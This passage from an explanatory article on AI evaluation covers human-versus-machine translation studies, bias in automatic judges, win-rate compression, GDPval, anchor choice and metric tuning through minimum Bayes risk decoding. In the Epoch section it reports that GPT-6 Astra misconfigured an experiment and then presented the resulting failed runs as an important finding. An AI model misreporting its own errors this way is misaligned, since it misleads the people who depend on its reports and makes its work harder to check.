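| Sum of error severities (lower is better) | 12.15 | 11.25 | 12.56 |

The human translator ranks first, second or third depending on the row. The human ranks last of the three under the MQM-style penalty because serious errors, which carry the largest penalties, are mostly errors of meaning.

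The overall winner therefore depends on how much accuracy should count. If accuracy has weight w and fluency has weight 1 − w, the human trails Dubformer by 2.84w on accuracy and leads by 3.00(1 − w) on fluency. Dubformer wins when w is above about 0.51, so a slight preference for accuracy is enough to put it ahead. Against Claude, the human stays ahead until w reaches about 0.84.

The same split appeared in 2018, when the judges in Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's study leaned towards the machine for the accuracy of single sentences and towards the human for fluency. Popov and colleagues suggest that the best systems may have passed human translators in accuracy, and the evidence is good for the set of texts they used. But their study covered only one language pair, one human translator and systems from 2024. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which had a system in the test, though it came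 sixth of eight for accuracy. Newer systems may have closed the gap in fluency since.

A smaller check at WMT 2025 gave a similar result. A researcher with experience of human translation re-annotated 40 English–Serbian documents, marking especially natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. The natural passages made up about 4.2 per cent of the words in the human translation, about 3.5 per cent in Gemini's, and about 1 per cent or less in most of the others. GemTrans, a middling system, had the most, at 5.7 per cent, but also made many grammatical errors. Counting errors gives no credit for good writing, but in this case the credit was too small to put the human translation ahead of Gemini overall.

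### Texts that machines get wrong

The Last Translation Benchmark covers the opposite case, collecting texts that people can translate and machines can't. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Each contributor wrote or found a difficult text, translated it, and wrote rules that a correct translation must satisfy. A language model then checked the contributor's translation and those of up to ten systems against the rules. The organisers accepted an example only if the human translation passed and all but two of the systems failed at least one rule. A second contributor who knew both languages reviewed it.

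One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The human translator got the nurses' gender right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all used a Czech word for female nurses, although the men's record shows that they are men.

On 911 selected texts, the human translations passed all their rules 90 to 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on which model checked them. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 37 to 44 per cent of the time. This gap can't measure how far people are ahead in general, because the organisers selected texts on which machines fail, and the same person wrote the rules and the human translation.

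To deal with the second problem, the team asked 22 other people who knew both languages to score translations of 317 of the examples. Without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini 77.0. After reading the rules, they gave them 90.8 and 68.1. The human translations led even before the annotators knew what to look for, but by about 4 points instead of 23. Some of the larger gap may reflect the contributors' own view of what mattered. Competent readers may also overlook serious mistakes until someone points them out, in which case ordinary human evaluation scores machine translations too highly.

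WMT's results and the benchmark's can both be right. A system may do better than a hired translator across a set of news articles and still make mistakes that the translator never would. If those mistakes are rare, they barely affect the average score.

### Automatic judges undervalue human text

So far people have done the judging. Most current win rates come from automatic judges, and these have trouble with human text in particular.

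This problem appeared in translation as soon as WMT had metrics score human translations alongside machine ones. BLEU's correlation with human judgments fell sharply in 2020 when a human translation was added. *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* found that most reference-based metrics also agreed less well with expert MQM scores when human translations were included. Metrics trained or tuned on machine output have had little exposure to the freer wording that good translators use, and can penalize it as error.

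Language models that judge from the source alone can't make that mistake, but they make others. In 2025 WMT had GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A score its human references. The Icelandic reference had the second-lowest average of the 13 they scored, yet human annotators put it first in its language pair by 10 points. Command A, which its developers hadn't optimised for Icelandic, scored it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Such judges can still help find bad references, as the Hindi case showed, but a low score may mean only that the judge handles the language poorly.

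The Last Translation Benchmark has the clearest evidence. Zouhar and colleagues asked six language models to score translations of its 911 texts on a scale of 0 to 100, without showing the models the rules.

| Judge | Human translations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the rules | 81.4 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| People, with the rules | 90.8 | 68.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 81.7 | 87.2 | 66.0 |
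| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 73.9 | 81.2 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.4 | 82.5 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.8 | 95.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.9 | 72.1 | 62.8 |

All six models scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones, but people scored them lower. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 23 of the 29 systems above the human translations, including Google Translate, which people scored at less than half the human level. An older quality-estimation version of COMET scored the human translations below all 29 systems.

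Three of the six judges aren't Google models, so judges' tendency to favour their own output can't be the whole explanation. A simpler reason is that a model that misreads a sentence when translating will probably misread it when judging too, and so mark the correct translation as wrong. The same six models did far better when they had the rules, which told them what to check. The organisers chose these texts to mislead models, so the bias is probably smaller on ordinary texts.

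Language models may also simply favor the way language models write. Walter Laurito and colleagues tested this outside translation in *AI–AI bias* (2025). They asked models to choose between two items of the same kind, such as consumer products, scientific papers or films, with one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the item described by a language model. People showed the same tendency, but less strongly. The human comparison matters because the machine-written descriptions may be clearer, so only a preference stronger than people's counts as bias.

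### What a win has to control for

A bias of this kind can turn a loss into apparent parity. Suppose people prefer a model's answers to the human reference on 40 per cent of items. An automatic judge agrees with people on five items in six, and on the rest it picks the machine-written answer whatever its quality. The model's win rate is then

5/6 × 40 + 1/6 × 100 = 50 per cent

Checking the judge on pairs of model answers, as Rafailov and colleagues did, can't reveal such a bias. To claim that a model beats people, researchers need to check the judge on pairs with one human answer and one model answer.

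Human judges need conditions that let them see the differences between human and system outputs, which for translation has meant whole documents, expert knowledge of both languages and several minutes per passage. A fair test also gives the human writer and the system the same information, and gives the judge at least as much. Otherwise a translator can lose points for hearing a speaker correctly, or gain them by working from a corrected transcript that the systems never received. WMT's Czech speech references had that advantage in 2025, because the translators' side had first used the video to correct the transcripts.

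The choice of human translator is the hardest thing to control for. One remedy is to score a second, independent human translation and see how far apart the two are. In WMT's English–German results for 2020, the two ordinary human translations differed by 0.16 penalty points, and the best machine was 1.1 points behind the weaker of them, so the humans clearly won. In 2024, GPT-4 was 0.4 points ahead of the better human translation, but that lead was smaller than the 0.5-point gap between the two human translations.

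## What does a win rate mean once models beat the reference?

In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored WMT's human reference in 9 of 15 language pairs. If systems keep improving after they pass the reference, their scores for similarity to it go down. Their win rates against it keep rising, but in smaller and smaller steps, until two systems of clearly different quality have almost the same win rate.

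### Similarity scores peak at the reference

BLEU gives a perfect score to an exact copy of the reference and a lower score to any other wording, even one that corrects a mistake in the reference or makes its meaning clearer. Suppose translations differed only in quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a metric started at 100 and took off one point for every point of difference from the reference's quality. If the reference had a quality of 80, translations of quality 70 and 90 would both score 90. If a system improved from 80 to 95, its score would fall from 100 to 85. Real translations also differ in wording and style, so the pattern is messier, but the score still peaks at the reference.

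COMET's design doesn't force such a peak, because COMET predicts a human score and also reads the source text. But it was trained on data from years when most systems were worse than the references, so it may have learned that a translation far from the reference is usually a bad one.

In *Beyond Reference*, Noh and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction that lets an output score higher than the reference. Their program, ResuMe, estimates how much better or worse the output is than the reference, and they add this estimate to an ordinary metric's score. If the metric gives an output 0.85 and ResuMe adds 0.2, the total is 1.05, more than the 1.0 that the reference gets for matching itself. They found that the combined scores agreed better with human judgments, both on single passages and on whole systems. The correction works only if ResuMe can detect when unfamiliar wording is an improvement,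 and many metrics have failed to do this with good human translations.

The tests that researchers use to compare metrics have a similar ceiling. They score each metric on its agreement with human annotators, so a metric that detects errors the annotators missed loses marks. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) scored groups of human annotators the same way, on their agreement with other annotators. The best metrics often did as well as these annotators or better. The researchers advise against concluding that metrics now judge translations as well as people do, and they ask whether these tests can still measure progress. Popov and colleagues' results support that doubt, since their slower, more thorough professionals found many errors that WMT's annotators had missed.

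### How a win rate gets compressed

A win rate has no peak at the reference, since a judge can always prefer a better answer. But it can't go above 100 per cent, and it becomes harder to raise as it gets closer. The Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to turn votes into a ranking, shows how quickly this happens. It gives each AI model a strength, s, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

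P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

The win rate depends only on the difference in strength between the two models. Equally strong models each win half the time, and a model that is stronger by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. In the table below, model B is always 0.4 stronger than model A, and only their distance from the anchor changes.

| Strength above the anchor (A, B) | A's win rate | B's win rate | Gap | Items needed per model |
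|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 points | about 400 |
| 1, 1.4 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 7.1 points | about 550 |
| 2, 2.4 | 88.1% | 91.7% | 3.6 points | about 1,100 |
| 3, 3.4 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 points | about 2,600 |

The last column shows how many comparisons with the anchor each model needs before researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. It assumes a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and separate items for each model. If p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, the number is

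n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Win rates vary less at random near 100 per cent, which by itself would reduce the number of items needed. From the first row to the last, the bracketed part of the formula falls to about a sixth of its value. But the squared gap falls to about a fortieth, so the test needs more than six times as many items.

GPT-4's win rate of 95.3 per cent against AlpacaEval's first anchor puts it in the last row. On the benchmark's 805 instructions, a model 0.4 stronger than GPT-4 would have shown a significant lead over it only about a third of the time. If the anchor had been as strong as GPT-4, the test would have needed only half as many instructions.

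Converting win rates back into strengths spreads the scores out again, but higher scores are more uncertain. On 805 items, a measured win rate of 50 per cent corresponds to a strength between about −0.14 and 0.14 relative to the anchor, while 95.3 per cent corresponds to a strength between about 2.7 and 3.4.

The same compression occurs when the anchor is much too strong. Two models that are 3.4 and 3 units below it on the formula's scale win 3.2 and 4.7 per cent of the time. On a real test, win rates can also level off sooner than the formula predicts, because the formula treats all items alike. If a tenth of the tasks need a kind of file that a model can't produce, its win rate can't pass 90 per cent, however good its other work is.

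### GDPval compares models with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, has one of the most carefully made human anchors of any preference benchmark. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP, then selects the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay within them. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and film editors, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

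People with at least four years' experience in these jobs, and 14 on average, wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the professional's own deliverable, which serves as the anchor. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to use supplied notes and screenshots to write a guide to managing reservations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three rounds of human review. The published results come from a "gold" subset of 220, five per occupation.

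Graders from the same occupation see the request and the files, then rank the unlabelled deliverables and explain their choice. One comparison takes more than an hour. In the first round, each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, making nine comparisons per model on each task. This setup provides the expert judges, full context and ample time that critics of the early parity claims in translation had asked for.

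The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised machine work could have marked it up or down. Human graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, and an automatic grader that OpenAI trained agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. OpenAI offers the automatic grader as a cheaper substitute but still recommends human experts.

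Disagreement of this size can lower a strong model's win rate. Suppose, ignoring ties, that each grader picks the better deliverable with the same probability on every task. If graders agree 71 per cent of the time, that probability is about 82 per cent, so a model that was better every time would win only 82 per cent of its comparisons. The win rate could go higher, because graders should make fewer mistakes as the difference in quality grows. Even so, some of a model's remaining losses may be on tasks where the professional did no better.

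GDPval's win rate has an upper limit if models are compared only with the human baseline, and the leading models have moved a long way towards it. Patwardhan and colleagues list "no 'upper limit'" among GDPval's advantages because researchers can replace that baseline with increasingly strong models. They argue that this allows continuous evaluation, whereas other benchmarks can saturate quickly.

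### From 14 to 85 per cent

The table gives GDPval scores that OpenAI has published, counting both wins and ties.

| Published | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 13.7% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
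| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Press reports from BusinessGhana and CoinGeek give the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives the figure for GPT-5.2. The April scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. A 2026 conference poster by GDPval's developers gives an intermediate top score of roughly 74 per cent.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, that performance had more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-5.5's score is already too high to double, however capable OpenAI's next models are. Compression is already visible in the table. The best score rose by 23.3 points from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.2, and by 14.0 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those gains correspond to increases in strength of 0.99 and 0.84, so progress appears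 to slow much more in points than in strength. The strength figures are rough because the model doesn't account for ties, which the scores here count as wins.

Small gaps at the top of the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Researchers would need about 5,900 independent comparisons per model to reliably detect a difference between 83.0 and 84.9 per cent. The 2025 design gives 1,980, and these aren't independent, because each task is used for nine of them. Extra graders reduce the effect of one person's taste, but they don't make the 220 tasks more representative. In OpenAI's April table, the more expensive Pro versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 score 82.3 and 82.0 per cent, slightly below the ordinary versions. Gaps this small could be real or due to chance.

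Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, notes that the public leaderboard has two headline figures, a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. Epoch's chart shows the win rate by default, while OpenAI's announcements have featured wins plus ties. The difference can be large. If a fifth of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, the same verdicts would give it 64.9 per cent for wins alone, 74.9 per cent with half credit for ties, and 84.9 per cent for wins plus ties. Arora calls GPT-5.2's 70.9 per cent a "win rate", although OpenAI's figure includes ties.

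The choice matters most around 50 per cent. Patwardhan and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 47.6 per cent but write that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks". OpenAI's announcement has "just under half", which matches the score. Even 50 per cent wouldn't have meant parity, since this measure counts ties as wins.

A model can also win for different reasons. In the first round, graders often preferred Claude Opus 4.1 for its formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. A client would care about those squares, but the gain doesn't mean that GPT-5 had become better at legal or engineering work.

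### Winning isn't the same as being good enough

A judge who compares two deliverables doesn't have to decide whether either is acceptable. The winner may still contain an error that makes it unusable, or both may be adequate. Epoch has instead tested models against a fixed standard, and its results look very different from GDPval's.

In October 2026 Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

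*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how Epoch scored AI models' work against lists of requirements that it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The paper counts this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the same work from an employee or sent it back. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

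In one task, which involved a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader comparing two polished reports could easily miss a mistake like that, particularly without checking the experiment's settings.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

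GPT-5.5, an older model, had matched or beaten professionals in 84.9 per cent of comparisons on GDPval. The two results are compatible because the tasks and the standards differ. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, can be done alone in one go, and exclude work that depends on tacit knowledge, private software or talking to other people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context, and Epoch's tasks require models to find more of the context themselves. A deliverable with one serious flaw can also beat a professional's work on GDPval yet fail Epoch's standard, which requires it to meet every requirement on a list.

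Epoch's test has its own weaknesses. Eleven tasks at one small organisation are a narrow sample of office work. Epoch also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. That makes sense for a test meant to track unsolved problems, but it lowers the average score. Demanding a perfect score on every requirement may also be stricter than what managers normally accept from employees.

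Changing the standard can affect the result as much as changing the anchor does. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that graded AI work on a nine-point scale. In late 2025, models reached 7, or "minimally sufficient", in about 65 per cent of tasks. At the stricter standard of 9, or "superior", their chance of success never exceeded 50 per cent at any task length. Fixed standards also saturate once models meet them, but until then the meaning of a pass doesn't depend on an opponent.

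### Middling anchors rank models best

Researchers who only want to rank models can choose whichever anchor separates them best. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 candidate anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. They had five AI judges each compare every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the results and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with a single anchor, and measured how far the ranking changed.

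The results below are for the judge DeepSeek-v3. The third column compares each ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes.

| Anchor | Kendall's tau with the all-pairs ranking | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

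OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the group and the worst anchor on both measures. With o3 as the anchor, the ranking reversed about 21 of the 231 pairs of models, compared with about 5 for Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the group. Very weak models such as Llama 4 Maverick also made poor anchors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw the same pattern with the other judges and on AlpacaEval's instructions.

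The evidence against extreme anchors is stronger than the evidence for any particular anchor. Gemma came first on agreement with the all-pairs ranking but fifth on agreement with people, while Qwen3 32B came first with people and was about average on the other measure. The all-pairs ranking also comes from the same judge, so a tau of 0.957 shows only that using one anchor lost little. The much lower agreement with people shows that most of the judge's disagreement with human voters remains even with a well-chosen anchor.

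The researchers explain the pattern by counting how many comparisons help separate models. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. If two models both lose to the anchor on a prompt, a plain win-or-loss verdict doesn't show which of them is better.

Suppose 20 models are each compared with an anchor on one prompt. If 10 beat it and 10 lose, 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 possible pairs of models get different verdicts. If only 2 beat it, the number falls to 2 × 18 = 36. An anchor in the middle of the group yields the most information, but even then win-or-lose verdicts separate only about half the pairs on any one prompt.

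Arena-Hard's judge also records whether a win is slight or clear, which separates a few more. Two models got different verdicts 45 per cent of the time with o3 as the anchor, and 61 per cent with o3-mini, the highest share of the 22. Arena-Hard's developers had already chosen o3-mini as the anchor for the hard prompts, which was a good choice for this group of models. But o3-mini will move from the middle of the group towards the bottom as newer models join the leaderboard.

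Don-Yehiya and colleagues then calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. They assumed that one model does better than another on 55 per cent of the prompts where the two get different verdicts. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs 617 such prompts to detect this edge with 80 per cent power. With o3 as the anchor, only 45 per cent of prompts separate the two models, so the benchmark needs 617 / 0.45, or about 1,372 prompts. With o3-mini as the anchor it needs 1,012, which is still more than the 750 in Arena-Hard.

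Larger differences take far fewer prompts to detect. If the better model does better on 60 per cent of the separating prompts, 341 prompts are enough even with o3 as the anchor. For small differences, a more sensitive test that uses the size of each win lowers the requirement for an average anchor from 1,143 prompts to 930, which is still more than Arena-Hard has. A two-sided test, which researchers need if they don't know in advance which model is better, would raise the 1,372-prompt requirement by about a quarter.

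### Preferences can go in circles

Ranking models through a single anchor depends on transitivity, meaning that if A is better than the anchor and the anchor is better than B, then A is better than B. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption by giving each model one strength. Real preferences may violate transitivity, even when the judge never makes a mistake.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of task, and the judge ranks three models as follows.

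| Kind of task | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

Suppose a test set is split equally between coding, mathematics and writing. Model A beats model B on coding and mathematics, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and mathematics. If C is the reference, B has a win rate of 67 per cent and A only 33, although A beats B on two thirds of the prompts when the two are compared directly. A ranks first if B is the reference, and C ranks first if A is. More prompts of the same kinds wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because each ranking is correct for its reference.

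In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in AlpacaEval. They found that AI judges' preferences weren't always transitive and that the ranking of models depended on the anchor. When they compared every model with every other model and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results, Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

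That is a modest gain for a lot of extra work. With 22 models, comparing all pairs takes 231 sets of comparisons, while using a single anchor takes 21. Comparing all pairs also doesn't remove the circles. In the example above, the Bradley–Terry model would give A, B and C the same strength, which is a fair summary but hides that each is best at something different.

The anchor study suggests that circular preferences do limited damage to rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that transitivity sometimes fails, but their best anchor gave almost the same ranking as comparing every pair of models, which would have been impossible if preferences were strongly circular. Circularity is therefore likely to matter most for models of similar quality with different strengths, such as the leading models in GDPval's first round, where Claude did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A new baseline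 with excellent formatting would remove one of Claude's advantages but leave GPT-5's accuracy as useful as before.

### Would a stronger baseline solve the problem?

Patwardhan and colleagues propose replacing GDPval's human baseline with increasingly strong models, which would reduce the compression of scores near 100 per cent. Two models that now score 95.3 and 96.8 per cent would score about 50 and 60 per cent against a baseline as strong as the weaker one, and telling them apart would take 400 items each instead of 2,600.

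The new baseline shouldn't be stronger than all the models under test, though. If OpenAI always used the best available model, most competitors would lose most of the time, as they did against o3. The best choice depends on which models researchers want to separate. A model from the middle is probably best for ranking 22 models. A baseline close in strength to the two leading models is best for separating them, although comparing them directly would be even better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 200 direct comparisons would be enough to detect the same difference in strength. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also advise against using an anchor when there are three models or fewer.

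If a model became the baseline, a 50 per cent win rate would no longer mean parity with professionals, and readers would need another way to relate the result to human work.

The Bradley–Terry model can convert a win rate against a new baseline into an estimated win rate against professionals, assuming transitivity, the same kind of judge in both tests, and the same treatment of ties. It does this by multiplying odds. If the new baseline beats professionals 85 per cent of the time, its odds are 85 to 15. If a newer model beats the baseline 60 per cent of the time, its odds are 60 to 40. Multiplying the two gives 8.5 to 1, so the newer model should beat professionals about 89.5 per cent of the time. Transitivity might not hold, however. If the newer model beat the baseline only by laying out its slides better, it might do no better against professionals than the baseline did.

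Such estimates can be far off. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that compares models with one another. It publishes the results as Elo ratings, which work like Bradley–Terry strengths on a larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 1,493.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962.3. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.5 should beat Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. Their scores against professionals on GDPval, 84.9 and 67.3 per cent, imply that it would win only about 73 per cent of the time.

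The two tests differ in several ways, and GDPval's figures count ties as wins, so this isn't a clean test of transitivity. Disagreement among human graders could also have narrowed the gaps between the GDPval scores. But using the Elo ratings to estimate how the models compare with professionals, or the reverse, would give badly misleading numbers.

OpenAI's announcements have moved away from the human baseline. The results table for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, includes GDPval-AA ratings but no GDPval win rate. EconoTimes (2026) noted that the announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score either.

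Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* fixes its scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. On the usual Elo scale, the leader should beat DeepSeek about 82 per cent of the time but the runner-up only about 51 per cent of the time, so the top models are nearly level. The scale has no upper limit, as Patwardhan and colleagues wanted, so ratings can keep rising as better models join. But these ratings don't measure how often a professional would have done the job better, or whether a client could use the result.

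## What happens when systems are tuned towards the score?

A rating with no upper limit can still rise for reasons other than better work. Once developers know how a test scores answers, they can train a model to raise its score, or generate many answers and submit the one that scores highest. Usually part of the gain is real and part comes from flaws in the scoring. Translation researchers have tried to separate the two.

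Tuning to the metric is an old practice. The statistical translation systems of the 2000s added up several weighted scores, such as how often a phrase had a given translation and how natural the output sounded. In 2003 Franz Och proposed choosing the weights that gave the best result on the evaluation metric, and tuning to BLEU became routine. Because there were only a dozen or so weights to adjust, tuning could exploit BLEU's flaws only to a limited extent. For example, Preslav Nakov and colleagues found in 2012 that tuning to a smoothed, single-sentence version of BLEU made translations too short.

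### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A more powerful method applies the metric to every passage while the system is translating. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding has four steps.

1. The system generates many translations of the same passage by random sampling.
2. Each translation becomes a candidate, and the whole set also serves as pseudo-references, machine-produced stand-ins for a human reference.
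3. The metric scores each candidate against every pseudo-reference, and the program averages the scores.
4. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average.

If C is the set of samples, x the source text and u the metric, the output is the candidate h that maximises

(1/|C|) × Σ u(x, h, h′), summed over every h′ in C

The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from choosing a translation that differs from the true one. A variant that needs less compute skips the pseudo-references and picks the candidate with the best quality-estimation score.

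In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found that averaging COMET scores often failed to filter out rare mistakes, even though a candidate with an odd error has less in common with the rest. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence, working between English and German. In one German sentence, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. With COMET as the metric, the chosen translation was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." With a character-based metric, the chosen translation was clumsier but had the right year.

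A manual check of the mismatched numbers then showed that about 4.4 per cent of numbers were wrong when BLEU was used to choose the translation, compared with 7.2 per cent for one version of COMET and 16.6 per cent for another.

To find out why, they made small changes to correct German–English translations. Changing one digit in a number lowered COMET's average score by 0.024, while changing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so a translation with the wrong year could easily outscore a correct one because of its wording.

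This weakness matters less when COMET is used to compare ordinary systems, whose output contains fewer wrong numbers. Random sampling produces more of them, and MBR decoding then picks the sample that scores highest, even if it doesn't deserve the score. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples in which they had damaged a number or name and lowered the score. Translations chosen with the retrained COMET had fewer wrong numbers, but they still matched the source's numbers less often than translations chosen with BLEU.

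### Gains that people don't see

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag tested the method with a language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 translations of each passage and used one metric at a time to choose among them. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely next word at each step. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

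| Metric that chose the translation | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations selected using that metric. Translations selected using MetricX also scored well on XCOMET-XXL, and vice versa, but both sets scored much lower on chrF and BLEU. The table alone can't show which scores are right, since chrF and BLEU also give low scores to good paraphrases.

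Human raters therefore marked errors under MQM in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected using a single metric were generally no better than greedy ones. Some were significantly worse, including those selected using MetricX for Chinese–English, even though other learned metrics had scored them significantly higher.

In the Chinese–English user reviews, when MetricX was used to choose translations, the average fluency penalty fell from 0.51 to 0.22, but the accuracy penalty rose from 1.23 to 2.36. In one text, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet and will go out in the afternoon. The translation selected with MetricX was smooth but said that the seller didn't have the item in stock. This version of MetricX compares a candidate with the pseudo-references without using the source, so it can fail to penalize a fluent mistake that many samples share.

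Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems had more room to improve in fluency, whereas a modern language model is already fluent and mainly risks becoming less accurate. This explanation is plausible but untested, and only one rater scored each translation.

Combining metrics worked better. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Over all six language pairs, people rated the translations from one such combination significantly above those from greedy decoding. Different metrics miss different errors, so a bad translation is less likely to score well on all of them.

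### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that if a developer has tuned a system with COMET, evaluating it with a different metric often fails as a precaution. They use the term metric interference for cases where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to build and to evaluate a system. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it influences the system's training.

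Indirect interference was mild in their tests, in which they trained a small model on 80,000 examples selected from a pool of 10 million using a metric. For English–Chinese, the model scored better on all nine metrics when the examples were selected with CometKiwi than when they were selected at random. BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2, although it had not been used in the selection. Direct interference was stronger. When COMET was used to choose among 20 translations from a different model, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2.

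A simple calculation shows why a second metric may not help. Suppose the true quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of 2 points and the metric's random errors have one of 3. The highest-scoring of 20 candidates will then beat the average candidate by about 6.7 points on the metric. If s is the spread of quality and e the spread of errors, the expected gain in quality is

true gain = measured gain × s² / (s² + e²) = 6.7 × 4/13 = 2.1 points

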